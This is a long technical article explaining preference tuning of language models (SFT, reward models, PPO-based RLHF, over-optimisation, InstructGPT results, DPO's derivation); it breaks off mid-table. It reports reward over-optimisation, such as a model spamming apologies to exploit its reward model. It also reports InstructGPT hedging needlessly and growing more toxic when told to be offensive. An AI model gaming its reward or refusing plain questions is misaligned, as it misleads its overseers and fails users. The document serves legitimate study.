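# What preference tuning adds to instruction-tuned language models: PPO-based RLHF, DPO, SimPO and related methods

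## Instruction-tuned models and the training stage that follows

Preference tuning is a training stage for large language models that already follow instructions. The models have usually learned to do so through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, developers use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, to adjust the model so that it favours the better kind. OpenAI made this standard practice with InstructGPT in 2022, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO, 2024) use the same kind of comparisons but have simpler training procedures.

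Establishing whether preference tuning adds anything that more imitation would not is harder than it sounds. After SFT, a model can already hold a conversation and solve problems, and developers could add the better answer in each pair to the examples it imitates. Preference tuning also uses the worse answer, and what that answer could contribute depends on how a model assigns probabilities to answers.

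### The probability of an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". Their example model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and a lower probability to each other token. After "all" is added to the text, the model assigns 0.77 to "the". The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

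An answer of several hundred tokens works the same way. Since a product of several hundred fractions is minuscule, practitioners take logarithms and add them up:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *y_t* its token at position *t*, *y_{<t}* the tokens before that, and π the model. Each extra token can only lower the total, so long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, however good they are. (SimPO's design is partly a response to this.)

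Pretraining on web text produces a base model, which continues texts and has no particular habit of answering. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, to take the example in the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. SFT changes the habit with a collection of prompts and good answers. The exercise is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the answer count. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the one that *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives:

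$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the example answer a probability of 0.34, the loss is about 1.08. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11, and it reaches zero only when the model would produce that answer every time.

### What imitation leaves out

The SFT loss contains one answer. Raising its probability lowers the total probability of all other answers, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss does not distinguish a near miss from dangerous nonsense. Preference tuning differs, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, in that "it also tells the language model what not to say".

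*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates the difference between SFT and DPO with a prompt that has only three possible answers and a single comparison, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. If a model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, it ranks the pair perfectly and its DPO loss is zero. Its SFT loss on answer 1 is about 1.6, and further SFT would raise the probability of answer 1 until it reached 1. DPO leaves the model free to put 0.8 on answer 3, which is useful if answer 3 is better than anything in the data but risky if it is bad, because the data contains no comparison involving answer 3.

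*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives a different reason for going beyond imitation. If half of all people hold some misconception, a good model should be able to identify it but should not state it as true in half of its answers on the subject. This is a strong argument against imitating raw web text but a weaker one against SFT, since whoever assembles the SFT examples can leave the misconception out.

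Another practical reason, which Rafailov and colleagues note, is that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. They can judge an answer without knowing how to produce it.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the *chosen* one (written *y_w*, for winner) and the *rejected* one (*y_l*, for loser). The labels are relative, so the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair from a public dataset in which a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer starts by admitting ignorance and then falsely asserts that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. SFT on that chosen answer would teach the model a falsehood, but the answer can still be useful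 as part of a comparison.

The judgements can come from paid annotators, votes on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, or other language models acting as judges, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four answers at a time, so each ranking yielded six pairs.

To learn from such pairs, most methods need a link between "this answer won" and some underlying quality. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a numerical score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

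$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so judges should prefer the first answer in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. The model therefore allows for judges who disagree or make mistakes. It also leaves the absolute level of the scores undetermined, a property that matters for the derivation of DPO.

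### The reference model and KL divergence

Training a model for high scores without restraint can go badly wrong. As the three-answer example suggests, comparisons cover a tiny part of what a model could write, and training can push the model toward outputs they don't cover. Most methods therefore keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, and discourage the trained model from moving too far from it. The copy is normally the *SFT checkpoint*, the saved state of the model after SFT.

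The standard measure of "too far" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If the reference gives two answers equal probability and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37.

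RLHF subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a constant β, from the score the model is trained to maximize. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The learned score is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers. DPO includes the reference model in its loss, while SimPO doesn't use one.

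### The usual order of training, with Olmo 3 as the example

After pretraining, developers commonly run SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Most companies publish only the finished model, so outsiders can't see what each stage did. Olmo 3 is an exception, which is why it is the running example here.

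Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Olmo 3* and release the checkpoint and training data for every stage. The two versions relevant here are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

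For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team ran SFT twice through about 2.27 million examples. The DPO stage drew on a pool of 200,000 prompts, with one preference pair each, in a single pass. RLVR used about 105,000 prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. The three later stages together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

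The boundary between preference tuning and RLVR is not sharp. In Olmo 3's RLVR stage, a checker compares the final answer to a math problem with a known one and returns 1 or 0, and for code it runs tests. But the stage also includes open-ended chat prompts, for which another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1. Such a grade is much closer to a preference than to a verified result. RLVR also doesn't have to follow SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model.

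### How recipes changed between 2022 and 2026

The three-stage order emerged in the middle of this period. Lambert (2026) traced the history of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on 20 November 2026. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, thinks recipes changed more in the last year than in the three before it.

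InstructGPT set the pattern for 2022 and 2023. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a separate *reward model* to score answers, using comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then optimised the language model against those scores on 31,000 prompts. The optimiser was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Preference tuning was the main stage of this process and the last one.

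By 2024 the training loop had become longer and, in some places, simpler. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how Meta trained Llama 3 over six rounds without PPO. In each round, a reward model was used to select the best of many sampled answers, and Meta ran SFT on those answers, followed by DPO. Late that year, the Allen Institute reduced the open recipe to SFT, DPO and RLVR with Tülu 3. It coined the name RLVR for the last stage, which was still small and used around 10,000 prompts.

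In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the main stage of training and reduced SFT to preparing the model beforehand and cleaning up the results afterwards. Preferences remained part of the final stage, where DeepSeek combined checkable rewards with reward models trained on general preferences.

In the recipes of 2026, a developer first trains a shared SFT model, then turns it into several specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and finally merges their skills into one student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The student writes its own answers, and at every token training pulls its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist by reducing the KL divergence between them. RLHF also uses a KL divergence, but as a penalty that keeps the model close to its reference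 model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced MOPD in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use more than ten teachers each, Kimi K3 uses nine, and Lambert lists the latest GPT models among the adopters.

Lambert and Timbers say the shift happened partly because training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another, and partly because separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Not every developer has followed the shift. Microsoft also trained specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, but merged them by SFT on their written-out reasoning.

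Preference tuning has probably not gone away, because developers train the specialists with what Lambert calls "older-style post-training recipes". But a distinct preference stage between SFT and RLVR, as in Olmo 3, is now one design among several. The leading companies now use about 55% of their compute for post-training, up from 5% in early 2024, according to an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in Lambert's slides. They do not publish scores for each stage, so most of the usable evidence comes from open models, which are smaller and often older.

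### Three comparisons

That evidence rests on three kinds of comparison, and people often quote their results side by side as though they measured the same thing.

The **before-and-after comparison** tests one model at the SFT checkpoint and again after preference tuning, which Olmo 3's public checkpoints make easy. The difference in scores measures the stage's total effect, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to run it. It does not show what caused the effect, because the stage adds extra training, new text and the contrast between answers all at once. In the Think model's DPO data, the chosen answers come from Qwen3 32B, a capable model from Alibaba, and about 34,000 of the 200,000 prompts come from sources that the SFT stage had not used. A gain could in principle come from those answers and prompts alone.

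The **chosen-only control** addresses much of this problem. Researchers start from the same SFT checkpoint, discard the rejected answers, and run further SFT on the chosen ones, so both arms use the same prompts and good answers. If preference tuning still performs better, imitation of those answers cannot explain the difference. Ettinger and colleagues ran this control for Olmo 3, and their result is important evidence about what preference tuning adds.

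The control has limits. It needs sensible settings, because SFT with a poor learning rate will do worse than almost any method. It also removes both the rejected answer and the constraint toward the reference model, so if the control model gets worse, part of the reason may be that nothing kept it close to the reference model. And the control cannot rule out that SFT on better answers would have done just as well.

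The **instruct start** applies preference tuning to an "instruct" model that a company has already released. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used both this set-up and a cleaner one in *SimPO*. In the cleaner "Base" setting, they ran SFT themselves on public data, so the starting model had been trained only by imitation. In the "Instruct" setting, they started from the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their tables label both starting points "SFT", but they acknowledge in a footnote that the released models may already have been through the full RLHF process. Llama 3 probably had, given the six-round recipe described above.

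Before preference tuning, the Llama model that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned themselves won 6.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, and the off-the-shelf one won 26.0%. In this chat test, a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. An instruct model has probably had some preference tuning already, so its gains show the effect of another round. That is useful to know for anyone who wants to improve a downloaded model, and the gains allow a fair comparison of DPO and SimPO when both start from the same model. They cannot measure what preference tuning adds to imitation, because the starting score may already include part of that effect. Comparing the Base and Instruct settings doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model either, since the preference pairs came from a stored dataset in the Base setting and from the model's own answers in the Instruct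 setting.

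## Reward models and PPO: the original form of RLHF

The original form of RLHF puts a reward model between the human judges and the language model. OpenAI worked out the method on a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to many kinds of instructions and produced InstructGPT.

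Starting from an SFT checkpoint, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and annotators rank them.
2. Developers train a reward model on the rankings.
3. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. PPO adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI repeated steps 3 and 4 in batches of 512 answers until the model had written about 256,000. People take part only in the first step. After that, the reward model can score as many answers as the developers have the resources to sample.

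### Fitting the reward model

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number. The result reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score *r(x, y)*. The training loss follows directly from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

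If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on training. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, OpenAI could shift all the scores so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero.

For InstructGPT, each ranking covered four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because the same answer could be used in up to eight separate updates. The team prevented this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch.

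To test how well a reward model predicts the choices of annotators it wasn't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted an annotator's choice nearly as well as a second annotator would.

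Average accuracy can hide systematic errors, though. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model overvalued length, so a language model trained on its scores would be rewarded for length that readers don't want.

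### The objective and its optimum

In steps 3 and 4, developers maximise the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and later use to derive DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

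The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *Z(x)* is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. When β is 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Their sum is 2.79, and dividing by it gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β squares the factors and moves much more of the probability to the third answer:

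| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer 2 (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer 3 (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

A model that always gave answer 3 would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 1.61. With β at 1, its score after the penalty would be 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 an unchanged model would get, so the penalty preserves some variety in the answers.

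The formula also implies that the optimal policy only reweights the reference model's own answers. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare one needs a very high reward to become common. In theory, then, at the exact optimum for each prompt, RLHF makes the SFT checkpoint's better answers more frequent and adds no new ones. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so its effects can depart from this result.

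Real training also stops well short of the optimum. At the optimum, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by *e*^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which makes the multiplier about 5 × 10²¹. Probably no run gets that far, so the length of training must matter as well as β.

Developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the optimum. They sample answers from the model, score them and adjust the probabilities of the tokens in them. They can't compute the optimum directly for a real model because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible text. They also can't differentiate the score with respect to the model's parameters in the ordinary way, because sampling a token is a discrete choice.

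### How PPO adjusts the model

It would be crude to raise the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's score, because a score of 1.5 could be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. The same score would also apply to several hundred tokens, even though some helped and others didn't.

PPO deals with both difficulties through a *value function*, which for language models is usually another large network. It reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. A token's *advantage* measures how much better things went than predicted. With *V* for the value function and *r_t* for any reward that arrives at token *t*, the basic ingredient is:

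$$\delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

If the prediction is 0.6 before a token and 0.1 after it, the token's advantage is about −0.5, and training makes that token less likely. Implementations usually also include the differences at later tokens, so the estimate depends less on any one prediction. The reward model's score comes only at the end of the answer, but InstructGPT applied the KL penalty at every token, as part of *r_t*.

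Sampling is expensive, so PPO gets several updates out of each batch of answers. After the first update, however, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO keeps track of this with a probability ratio for each token, and limits how much the ratio can count:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{maximise}\;\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

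Here π_old is the model that generated the batch, *A_t* is the advantage, and ε is commonly 0.2. If a token has a probability of 0.10 under π_old and a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. When other updates have moved a token's probability the wrong way, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so training can undo the whole error.

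In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. On seven robot tasks, scored so that a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mainly because performance collapsed on one task. A KL penalty in place of clipping reached at most 0.74. Those networks had two layers of 64 units, so the results are weak evidence about language models. The InstructGPT team kept the clipping value of 0.2 but split each batch into eight parts and used each part once. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 at the first update, and clipping can have an effect only in the other seven.

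Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model, but many small steps could still take it far from the SFT checkpoint. The KL penalty discourages this drift.

PPO also needs a lot of memory. The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Lambert's textbook lists four models: the one in training, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. The first two are updated during training, which takes extra memory. For the largest InstructGPT, the four models had 175, 6, 6 and 175 billion parameters respectively, or about 724 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter. OpenAI kept the reward model and value function small partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Several later algorithms drop the value function, including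 group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is now popular for reasoning tasks. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

### Over-optimisation

PPO-based RLHF maximises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the third answer 2, when people would give it 0.2. True average quality is 0.34 under the reference model. It rises to 0.40 when β is 1, because training also moves probability away from the worst answer, then falls to 0.32 when β is 0.5 and approaches 0.2 as β shrinks further. The average score from the reward model keeps rising throughout. *Over-optimisation* is the phase in which the score still rises but true quality falls.

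An error like this can be hard to spot before optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the overrated answer has a reference probability of 2%. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks accurate on ordinary samples, but optimisation moves probability towards the rare bad answer.

Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation when they trained several summarisation models against the same early reward model, with different KL penalties, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One over-optimised model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees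 start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries had the same strange style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model began apologising persistently, and the training run collapsed.

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the gold one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

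$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where π_init is the model before optimisation and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each setting. The score rises at first and peaks where log *d* = *a/b* − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, which means a later and higher peak. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, made almost no difference to where the peak came.

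Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. They warn that this could depend on their settings. But Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of InstructGPT were poor with β at 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The two findings are probably compatible, because in a run of fixed length a model without a penalty drifts further and may have passed the peak by the end.

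Retraining the reward model with new comparisons of the improved model's answers should help, since the reward model's errors are worst on answers unlike those in its training data. If *a* and *b* stay constant, the formula implies that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds *b·d* log *k* to the final score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later experiments that also found that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

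Experiments that use the gold model in place of people can't detect cases where annotators' choices differ from what they, or anyone else, actually want. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

### InstructGPT: people and design

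InstructGPT is no longer a current product, but its paper is still unusually informative about what each training stage did. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a test of how well they agreed with researchers' rankings and how they handled sensitive text. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

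The annotators put helpfulness to the user first during training but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so OpenAI trained and evaluated against slightly different criteria.

The prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's API, and about 96% of the data was in English. The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all based on GPT-3. It also trained the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT on pretraining text during PPO, because PPO alone lowered scores on some benchmarks.

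### InstructGPT: preference, truthfulness and toxicity

On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is the most quoted result. A separate group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

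The 73.4% is the relevant figure for the value of comparisons over imitation, and it is large. It is close to a before-and-after comparison, but the SFT baseline is not the checkpoint from which PPO started. The baseline was trained on the example answers for 16 epochs, whereas PPO started from a model trained on them for two, with some pretraining text mixed in. There was also no control trained only on the chosen answers, so the result can't separate the effect of the contrast between answers from that of the additional data. The example answers were also short. Those for the contractors' own prompts, which made up most of the SFT data, averaged 38 tokens. The PPO model's answers may have been preferred partly because they were fuller, which a better set of examples could also have taught.

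More imitation data did not help when it was the wrong kind. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, against the SFT baseline, which was trained on about 13,000 examples.

The paper's automatic tests cover all the stages. For the largest models, they gave these results:

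| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
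| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scoring overstated the gains of the PPO models. This affects the rise from 27% to 75%, which looks like the clearest contribution of preference tuning in the table. In human ratings, the improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant". In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Since the comparison is with GPT-3, part of the improvement may come from SFT.

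InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. SFT alone achieved almost the same score, and the advantage over GPT-3 disappeared without the instruction. When told to be offensive, the PPO models were far more toxic than the SFT model. Preference tuning seems to have made the model more obedient, including when the instructions were harmful, as one would expect from annotators who put helpfulness first. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

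InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging from them.

### InstructGPT: losses on benchmarks and the pretraining mix

The model trained with PPO without pretraining text scored 8 to 14 points lower than the SFT model on reading comprehension, reasoning about passages and translation. OpenAI called such losses an "alignment tax", and later studies have found others.

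The remedy was to keep training the model to predict the next token of pretraining text during PPO. This adds γ times the log-probability of that text to the objective, with γ set to 27.8. The model trained on eight pretraining examples for each answer it wrote, which doubled the training time. Most of the benchmark losses disappeared (see the last column of the table), and annotators liked the answers about as much as before. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP and translation.

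A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the smallest model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts, which may be why it did little to preserve skills that those prompts rarely required.

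## Direct preference optimisation: the derivation and its assumptions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. When Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open reproductions of RLHF, and most open models called aligned had only been through SFT, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his post-training course. People did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn.

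Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the objective that PPO maximises in RLHF. Most later disputes about DPO concern the assumptions in that derivation.

### Solving for the reward

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective, given in the previous section, multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and divides by *Z(x)*. It gives the best policy for known rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

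$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the earlier three-answer example with β at 1, the optimal policy changed the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities, calculated from the unrounded values, are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding the logarithm of *Z*, which is 1.03, to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

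Nobody can compute *Z(x)* for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log *Z(x)*, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This equation describes the optimal policy π\*. DPO puts the model in training, π, in its place and adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

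$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the previous section, with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the *implicit reward*. The implicit reward is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

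Leaving out *Z(x)* loses no generality in theory. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). So the implicit reward can represent any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry, provided π can be any probability distribution.

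DPO needs two models, whereas PPO needs four. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training. In Lambert's lecture, the loss takes four lines of code.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss, with *r̂* for the implicit reward, has three factors:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta \;\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

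The bracketed term sets the direction of the update. Each training step follows the negative gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. SFT on the chosen answer would include only the upward push.

The sigmoid is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight rises towards 1 if training shifts the model towards the rejected response, and falls towards 0 as training shifts it further towards the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

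β scales the step, but it also sits inside the implicit rewards, and there it has the opposite effect. When β is 1, the weight falls to 0.12 as soon as the gap between the two log-probabilities has changed by 2. When β is 0.1, the gap has to change by 20. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the pressure eases, much as it does in RLHF.

### One pair, two outcomes

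Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −110. The rejected answer is then about 22,000 times more likely than the chosen one under the reference model, which is not unusual if the chosen answer is longer. The table shows two ways training might change this.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −120 | −115 | −125 |
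| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −110 | −125 | −135 |
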